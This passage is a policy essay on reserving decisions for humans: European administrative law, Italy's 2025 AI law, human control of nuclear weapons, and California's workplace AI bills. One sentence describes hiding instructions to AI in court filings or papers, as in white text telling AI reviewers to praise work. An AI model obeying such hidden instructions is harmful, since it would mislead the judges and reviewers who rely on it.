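Spanish and Italian lawyers have developed the idea of reserving whole functions for human decision, which the AI Act left out. They call it the "reservation of humanity" (*reserva de humanidad* in Spanish, *riserva di umanità* in Italian). Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, defines it as a human decision to exclude AI from certain areas because using it there would be inadequate under the rule of law. He treats supervision as a separate and less drastic technique, for areas where the law has accepted AI.

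Ponce Solé's argument concerns discretion, the freedom officials have when the law allows more than one answer. Officials who use it have to hear the people affected, weigh what is relevant and give legal reasons. Software with fixed rules settles the answer in advance, so nobody exercises discretion in the individual case. Software that learns from statistics lacks empathy, cannot infer the best explanation from incomplete facts, and cannot justify its choice in legal terms. He concludes that, given the present state of the technology, the law should forbid fully automating discretionary decisions unless a statute allows it and justifies doing so. AI could still support the official who decides.

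Other Spanish scholars disagree. Gamero, whom Ponce Solé quotes, sees no objection in principle to using algorithms for discretionary decisions, because discretion exists to let an administration adapt to circumstances, and a well-designed algorithm might be the best way to do that. Ponce Solé's case also weakens as machines improve. Language models already write fluent legal reasons, although those may not be the reasons that produced their answers.

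Two of his other points do not depend on the machine's defects. The first, taken from the legal scholar McCann, is that officials who can hide behind a machine's decision will stop taking responsibility for it. The second is an analogy with Spain's rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers. Legislators made that rule because secure employment helps officials resist pressure from politicians and private interests. Software that follows its operator's instructions lacks this protection.

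Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and officials have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Software may therefore bill a fee that the law fixes by vehicle weight, but it may not decide alone whether an unhygienic restaurant gets a warning, a fine or a closure order. Catalonia limits automation to acts that a program can decide by objective criteria. Spain's non-binding 2021 charter of digital rights reserves discretionary decisions for people unless other rules allow automation with safeguards.

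A legislature that wants to automate a decision can avoid these rules by replacing the official's discretion with a formula. The rules also have exceptions. A separate provision in German social law lets software make benefit decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, so a German welfare office may have more freedom to automate than a food-safety office.

### Italy's courts and its 2025 law

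In Italy, "reservation of humanity" usually means something weaker. Around 2019 the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, began to set conditions for decisions by algorithm, in cases that included the assignment of teachers to schools. One condition, according to Rossa's *Riserva di umanità*, is that a person must be able to check, validate or refute the automated decision. The court used the English phrase "human in the loop". An Italian lawyer may therefore say that a decision respects the reservation of humanity when an official has merely reviewed it. By contrast, *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, a set of slides by the Spanish-based scholar Pedraza Córdoba, defines the reservation as keeping AI systems out of the decision process.

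Italy's general AI law, Law 132 of 2025, took effect on 10 October 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Three of its articles apply the principle of reserving functions for human decision.

- **Courts (Article 15).** Judges must always make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings.
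- **Public administration (Article 14).** AI may support officials, but a person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible.
- **Professions (Article 13).** Lawyers, engineers and other professionals may use AI only for supporting activities, and human intellectual work must prevail.

The word "prevail" could be hard to apply. If AI drafts a contract in one minute and a lawyer spends an hour checking it, human work prevails when measured by time but not by who wrote the text.

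On 21 October 2025, a court in Milan ruled that a lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it, whether the text comes from the lawyer, a colleague or AI. A student's lawyer, contesting a school's refusal to move her up a year, had cited precedents that were actually about planning permission, building amnesties and reception centres. He admitted that he had found them with an AI tool, and the court reported him to the bar. The ruling gives lawyers a good reason to check what they sign, but it doesn't require them to write it themselves.

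A judge's signature could work the same way. Article 15 does not expressly forbid judges to ask a chatbot how to read a statute or which witness to believe. If a judge signs a judgment that follows the chatbot's answer, the parties may never find out, unless the text cites a law that does not exist. Litigants could also exploit the practice by hiding instructions to the chatbot in court filings, as academics have done in papers with white text telling AI reviewers to praise the work.

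In *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, Gallone, a member of Italy's Council of State, argues that the constitution and the AI Act together already reserve judging for people. He still wants technical and legal measures against automation bias, because a judge who uncritically adopts the machine's result would make the reservation meaningless. Italy's new AI law may add little here, since it creates no obligations beyond the EU's, according to the Sondrio bar association's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*.

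### Human control over nuclear weapons

The best-known function reserved for human decision is the use of nuclear weapons, a field that the AI Act excludes. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over that decision. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. The Lima statement is a political declaration, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

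In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence act to make it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Congress had drafted much of the act before the summit, so the act was hardly a response to it. A stricter 2023 bill, which never passed, would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

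Stanislav Petrov's case shows how much the wording of such rules matters. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet command centre when its computers reported an American missile launch. As Ponce Solé recounts, Petrov judged that it was a false alarm and did not act. His job was to assess the computers' reports before they reached the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If software did that job, a rule reserving only the decision to use the weapons for humans would still be met, but a leader with only minutes to respond would have little to go on except the software's report. The American policy of 2022 was broader because it kept a person in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

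### Three criteria for a list

Ponce Solé mainly argues for reserving for humans the decisions that machines make badly, so his list would get shorter as machines improved. To slow a gradual loss of control, legislators need criteria that apply even when a machine decides better than a person would.

The first criterion is irreversibility. Let *s* be what the state saves each year by handing over a function, *p* the yearly chance that people come to need it back, *L* the loss for each year they have to do without it, and *T* the number of years it takes to restore it. The handover pays only if

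*s* > *p* × *L* × *T*.

The disability agency saved about €25 million a year by replacing 388 caseworkers. If *p* is 1 per cent and *L* is €500 million, the handover would save money overall if the agency could rebuild its staff in under five years. If rebuilding took 20 years, the expected cost would be €100 million a year, four times the saving. For a nuclear launch, *T* is infinite. The figures are invented, but they show why a legislator should ask how long a function would take to restore as well as how often the software is wrong.

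The second criterion is coercive power, which covers arrest, imprisonment, the use of force, and the command of those who use it. To keep a government dependent on human police and soldiers, the law has to reserve each act for humans, not only the command. If only a human officer may make an arrest, a state that wants to double its arrests needs many more officers, whereas one person can send out a fleet of police drones if the law reserves only the order.

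The third criterion is the power to change the rules of delegation. It covers votes on legislation, the budget for staff who could take work back, the appointment of the people who supervise AI, and changes to the list itself. While people hold this power and understand how to use it, they can undo other handovers, which keeps *T* low for every function. If they lose it, *T* rises for all of them at once. Legislators who cannot assess a bill without the AI that drafted it would hold this power only in name.

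None of these criteria covers most of the insurer's work. AI could take all 1,000 jobs, and most jobs like them, while people still commanded the army, judged criminals and voted on laws. Reserving functions in this way protects the ability to take decisions back, but does little to keep the state or the economy dependent on people's work.

### What administrative law suggests

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks when governments and companies should let AI make decisions about how to govern AI. He compares AI with American administrative agencies, which are more expert than Congress and may pursue aims that Congress did not intend. Congress has long delegated power to these agencies, and Caputo draws on how it and the courts control them.

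Congress may delegate power to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be extremely explicit on questions of major importance. Caputo suggests similar limits on delegating to AI, and perhaps closing some areas to delegation. His examples are the thresholds at which an AI system's risks become critical and the military use of autonomous AI. People would design the rules in these areas themselves, or substantially instruct and oversee an AI that designed them.

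Elsewhere, procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A court that cannot tell whether an agency chose the right pollution limit can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, rather than plausible ones invented later. Agencies also have to publish proposed rules and answer public comments. Caputo would impose similar requirements on AI. For example, when a company uses AI to allocate its safety testers, the AI would have to explain the allocation, and a person would have to approve any huge change to it. By the same logic, the disability agency might let software choose the order in which it handles claims, but require an official to approve any change that would noticeably increase refusals.

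Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and notes that American administrative law is itself in upheaval. Its record on hard limits is also discouraging, since the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle in only two cases, both in 1935, although Congress has delegated enormous powers since. Procedural checks have constrained agencies more, but they may work less well on AI because a language model can produce a convincing reason for almost any decision. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings will make their real reasons easier to check than an official's, but courts could not rely on this until the research succeeds.

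### Who made the decision

A rule that reserves a function for human decision needs a test for whether a person made the decision or adopted the AI's. A signature is weaker evidence than the person's own account, and that account is unreliable. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians whom the AI had misled denied that it had influenced them.

Legislators could define a human decision by how the person reached it. The strictest rule would ban any use of AI in preparing the decision. This fits Pedraza Córdoba's definition but would be hard to enforce, since judges could use AI on their phones. A milder rule would let judges use AI to find documents and precedents, but not to recommend an outcome. It would also require them to explain a ruling unaided if an appeal court asked.

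A court could also measure how much AI advice influences its judges by withholding the advice in a random sample of cases. Suppose its judges decide 2,000 bail applications a year, 200 of them without the advice. If they detain 30 per cent of defendants without the advice and 45 per cent with it, the advice is changing many outcomes. A gap of less than about seven percentage points could be chance. The test would not show whether the advice makes rulings better or worse, and legislators would still have to decide how much influence is too much. But it would give them a figure to debate, and it would give judges regular practice in deciding without the advice.

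### If other states do not follow

How much a state loses by reserving a function for human decision depends mostly on whether speed decides the contest. It loses little with nuclear weapons, because a state whose submarines would survive a first strike can take time to retaliate, so its arsenal deters whether or not its rivals keep people in control. The Lima commitment is useful partly because each side would gain from keeping it even if the other did not, which matters when neither can inspect the other's software.

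Courts are similar. A country with 10,000 judges who cost €150,000 each spends €1.5 billion a year on them, which is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of a €2 trillion economy. A neighbour with automated courts would save that money and settle commercial disputes faster, which might attract some business, but automated courts would not help it defeat another country.

Cyber defence is different because an attack can spread through a network before a person has read the first alert, so a state that reserves each response for people could lose. It can instead have people set the rules, such as which networks the AI may attack in return, but the more it relies on rules written in advance, the closer it comes to leaving the decisions to AI. The pressure that leads Kulveit and colleagues to describe limits on AI as stopgaps applies fully in the economy.

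### A short list or a broad duty

A short list of reserved functions takes few people to monitor and little money to maintain, so governments have less reason to abandon it. The AI Act offers a rough comparison. Its outright bans have applied since February 2025, as planned, while legislators postponed the much broader high-risk duties. But few companies depended on the banned practices, so the bans faced little opposition.

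Rules that reserve decisions for humans are most commonly narrowed through exceptions. Ponce Solé describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a reservation of humanity in principle, despite its exceptions. To make exceptions harder to create, he argues that public bodies should be allowed to automate decisions only under a statute passed by elected representatives, a proposal he gives the slogan "No Automation Without Representation". A minister could then not widen an exception by decree.

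Constitutional protection would make a list even more durable. An ordinary majority in the Italian parliament could repeal Law 132. But De Luca (2023), reviewing Gallone's book *Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative*, reports that Gallone derives the reservation of functions for humans from human dignity and ranks it above ordinary legislation. If the Constitutional Court agreed, parliament could not remove the reservation by an ordinary vote, even if it repealed the law.

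## Alliances between those who fear present harms and those who fear loss of control

Even a constitutional rule lasts only while enough people defend it. Unions, consumer groups and many AI ethics researchers want oversight rules because software already harms people, while AI safety researchers want them because people may lose control of AI, or of society. If both groups back the same rule, it should be easier to pass and harder to repeal.

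The usual labels for present harms and loss of control, "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, are poor because discrimination will not end soon and a loss of control may not be far off. A gradual loss of control fits neither label, since it would begin with software that companies are already buying and could end in catastrophe.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that researchers in each camp "have good reasons to take seriously work done on the other". Those who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could shape what happens much later. Those who worry about the present could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

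The AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas went further in 2021 and borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties set aside a disagreement about principles and agree on a particular rule, each for its own reasons. They recommend this when the disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon and the practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible.

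They also compare other fields. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, and the press used the quarrel to caricature the field. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. A few chosen cases can't show that unity made the difference, but they make it plausible that legislators listen more to experts who ask for the same thing.

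Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down as AI changes, because the parties never worked out how far it went. It may also cut short an argument that would have led them to a better rule. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on principles so vague that everyone can accept them and nobody has to do anything. They regard any such alliance as a stopgap, and Kulveit and colleagues also call limits on AI a stopgap.

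### The complaint about attention

Some AI ethics researchers think that talk of catastrophe harms the people they want to protect. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to this concentration of power, so the two sides disagreed partly about whether to blame the machines or the companies.

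AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, makes a milder complaint. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention in the debate, while highly capable models already demand urgent governance".

The Future of Life Institute (2018) had already answered this kind of complaint, arguing that "there does not seem to be much tradeoff in terms of funding or talent" between the two kinds of work. It said that funding for both was growing and that few researchers had moved from one to the other, since someone who cares most about social justice would rather work on biased algorithms than on superintelligence. The institute conceded that the two might compete for media attention, and suggested that in theory nearly all the airtime could go to current problems.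 Advanced AI safety was still a very small field then, so the point about talent may no longer hold.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in survey experiments published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This result may not carry over to parliaments, where legislators have limited time to divide between the two issues.

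### A veto and a narrower bill

California's legislature has dealt with both kinds of concern in the same sessions. Its workplace bills are examples of oversight rules written by people who fear present harms.

In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required a person to oversee any decision by software to dismiss or discipline a worker. Both chambers passed it in September, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. Newsom agreed that unregulated software could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The bill would also have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main data for such decisions, and he thought this could prevent them from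 rewarding good staff. He first wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions worked.

McNerney promised to consult the governor's office and try again. The second bill, SB 947, narrowed as it moved through the legislature. The table compares SB 7, based on National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026); the June text of SB 947, based on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026); and the law itself, based on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

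| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion | Mainly discipline, dismissal and the closing of a worker's account | Discipline and dismissal |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| The reviewer's task | Oversee dismissals and discipline | Conduct "an independent investigation" | Corroborate the software's output |
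| Notice to the worker | Before use, in most cases | After the decision | After the decision |

The Assembly passed the final text 53 to 14 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate passed it 28 to 10 the next day, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

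### What the reviewer has to do

Under the new law, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

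Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, a reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or samples of work, but may also use the data that went into the software. A manager could therefore confirm a low productivity score by looking at the same scanner records that produced it. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) overstates the requirement when it reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence.

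Suppose a logistics company's software proposes to discipline or dismiss 1,000 people a year. If a manager spends 20 minutes checking each case against the scanner records, the work takes 333 hours a year, about a fifth of a full-time job. An independent investigation with interviews might take eight hours per case, which would occupy five people full-time. The amendment that replaced the investigation with corroboration therefore removed most of the human work the duty required.

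But the lighter duty is easier to enforce. At $50 an hour, a 20-minute check costs about $17, and the law's penalty is $500 per violation. Leaving aside damages and legal costs, skipping the check saves an employer money only if the chance of getting caught is below about one in thirty. For an eight-hour investigation, which costs $400, the threshold is 80 per cent. Enforcement is also easier because, once enforcers show that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. Otherwise every employer could claim that the software was only one factor among many, particularly since the law does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out.

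Dropping independent contractors from the law also matters, because California generally treats ride-hailing drivers as contractors. Drivers there in the same position as those who beat Uber in the Amsterdam court will probably get nothing from the law.

### Who supported the bill

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million union members, sponsored the bill. The legislature's analyses also list as supporters nurses, firefighters, an immigrant policy group and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality. A Teamsters official testified for the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which included landlords, hospitals and the League of California Cities. The California Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, complains in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill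 regulates low-risk uses and burdens employers with compliance costs and legal risk.

None of the supporters named in those analyses works mainly on loss of control. Smaller groups may have signed letters of support, but no AI safety organisation seems to have played a visible part. The bill's supporters did not argue from that fear either. McNerney told a hearing that workers deserved "a real person using judgment and compassion making the final call", according to a transcript from CalMatters. His slogan that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans" would also suit a loss-of-control campaign, but he was referring to supervisors and pay.

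The safety groups' absence is understandable. A rule about dismissals does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control, and organisations with small staffs have to choose which bills to work on. But those who worry about gradual disempowerment missed a chance to argue for keeping the independent investigation, which might have kept more people involved.

### A declaration that both camps signed

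The two camps did sign a declaration together that spring. A group met in New Orleans in January 2026 to draft principles, and in March it published the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signatories include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which all campaign on catastrophic risk. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the national union federation AFL-CIO, and TechEquity also signed. Other signatories include Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded an institute that studies AI's effects on workers and communities, and David Krueger and Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with four others. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the signatories range politically from the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon to the consumer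 advocate Ralph Nader.

Several of its 33 principles concern control. The first is that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which is close to the "human in command" idea that the EU narrowed in the AI Act. Others are that powerful systems should have an off-switch, that people should have the authority and capacity to override AI, and that AI should be designed not to enfeeble its users. One requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life, and another forbids AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future".

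Together, these principles describe a gradual loss of control better than any oversight law does. But the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of them, and Project Liberty Institute, one of the organisations, added that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

If the two directors of the insurer in the earlier examples vote to hand all 1,000 jobs to AI, humans have chosen to delegate, which satisfies the first principle. Whether they also needed democratic support depends on whether one insurer's decision counts as a major transition. A union would probably say it does, while a signatory from business would probably disagree. Stix and Maas warned against agreements of this kind, which last only until someone has to apply them.

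The organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, who preferred human control to speed by eight to one. Voters might answer differently if human control meant waiting five days for a loan.

The Future of Life Institute's earlier joint statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), was more specific. It called for governments to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The declaration repeats this demand, which is clear enough to write into law but would not help a warehouse worker dismissed by a scheduling program.

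### A reviewer as the aim or as a placeholder

When the legislature passed SB 947, Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the state labour federation, said, "We cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI". On this view, employers owe workers a decision made by a person, and the law achieves its purpose when a person makes that decision. For Kulveit and colleagues, requiring human review is useful mainly because it gives time to build better institutions. If review became an empty routine, they would have reason to replace it with another requirement, such as a minimum number of skilled staff.

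The two groups have reason to judge one clause of SB 947 differently. The law does not apply where a collective bargaining agreement explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management by other means. A union could therefore give up the human reviewer in return for, say, higher wages and limits on monitoring. That is reasonable if the law exists for employees, who can judge what they would rather have. But someone who wants society to keep depending on human judgment would see a few thousand people giving up a benefit that belongs to everyone, much as the lender's customers had little reason to keep loan officers in work. Still, unions have the strongest motive of anyone to keep human work from disappearing, so in practice they may protect it better than groups that think further ahead but have no members in the workplace.

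### Software that makes few mistakes

The case for SB 947 in the Assembly committee's analysis rests largely on examples of automated tools making mistakes. Amazon dropped a hiring tool that had learned, from CVs sent in mostly by men, to exclude women. Cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got high scores from a hiring tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. The committee also quotes the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* that predictive AI "often does not work at all".

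These are good reasons to have a person check the software now, but they become weaker as the software improves. The law's test also becomes easier to pass, because a manager who tries to corroborate an accurate score will nearly always succeed. The worry about gradual disempowerment, however, grows with these improvements, because organisations hand over more to software they can trust. A campaign that wins a rule by showing that the software fails may find it hard to keep the rule once the software works.

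Part of the labour case would survive even if the software were accurate. Suppose it correctly records that a worker has been late nine times, and the worker has been caring for a dying parent. A supervisor might excuse the lateness, which is what McNerney meant by compassion. But the test in the final text is whether the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A reviewer could generously call the record incomplete, but could also dismiss the worker without breaking the law.

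### Rules for uses and rules for capabilities

SB 947 regulates how employers use automated output against employees, whether that output comes from simple statistical scoring or the newest AI model. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, instead regulates developers. As Mithani (2025) explains in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, they must publish transparency reports, send assessments of potential risks to the state's emergency services office, and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter version, and in the same session he vetoed SB 7. Each camp has thus lost a broad bill to a veto and won a narrower one the following year, largely with its own supporters.

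People who fear a sudden takeover need rules on capabilities, because a rule on uses may come too late to stop a dangerous system. People who fear a gradual loss of control have more to gain from rules on uses, since the models involved may do nothing wrong. On this question they are closer to the unions than to much of the AI safety movement. AlgorithmWatch's concern about "highly capable models" also suggests that organisations working on present harms object to capability rules only when these crowd out other rules.

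But neither SB 53 nor SB 947 would apply when the insurer lets AI choose its products and close its offices. The insurer doesn't develop frontier models, and closing an office is not a disciplinary decision.

### Counting the jobs that go

Another bill Newsom signed, SB 951, comes closer to something both camps need. Large employers in California already have to give notice of mass layoffs. From January 2027, the notice must also say if AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the layoffs. The employer must list the number of people affected, their occupations, the tasks it is automating and the type of technology. The state's employment department will publish summaries.

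Such a notice helps a union's members prepare and bargain. It also gives people who worry about aggregate delegation one of the first official records of which work is passing to machines. Both groups can use it whether or not the software is accurate. They can also support it without agreeing on why automation is worrying, so it suits an incompletely theorized agreement better than most of the declaration's principles do.

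The record will have a large gap, because an employer that shrinks by not replacing people who leave files no notice. If the insurer gave up 100 posts a year this way, it could hand over most of its work to AI within a decade and never appear in the state's summaries. Unions and safety groups could jointly ask for an annual count of the staff who still do each main task without AI. They could also ask for a measure that would partly revive the independent investigation. If reviewers at the logistics company had to examine a random tenth of its 1,000 cases before seeing the software's proposal, at eight hours each, the work would take 800 hours a year, or half of one full-time job. This would give workers a real check on the software and ensure that the company kept someone who could judge a case without it.
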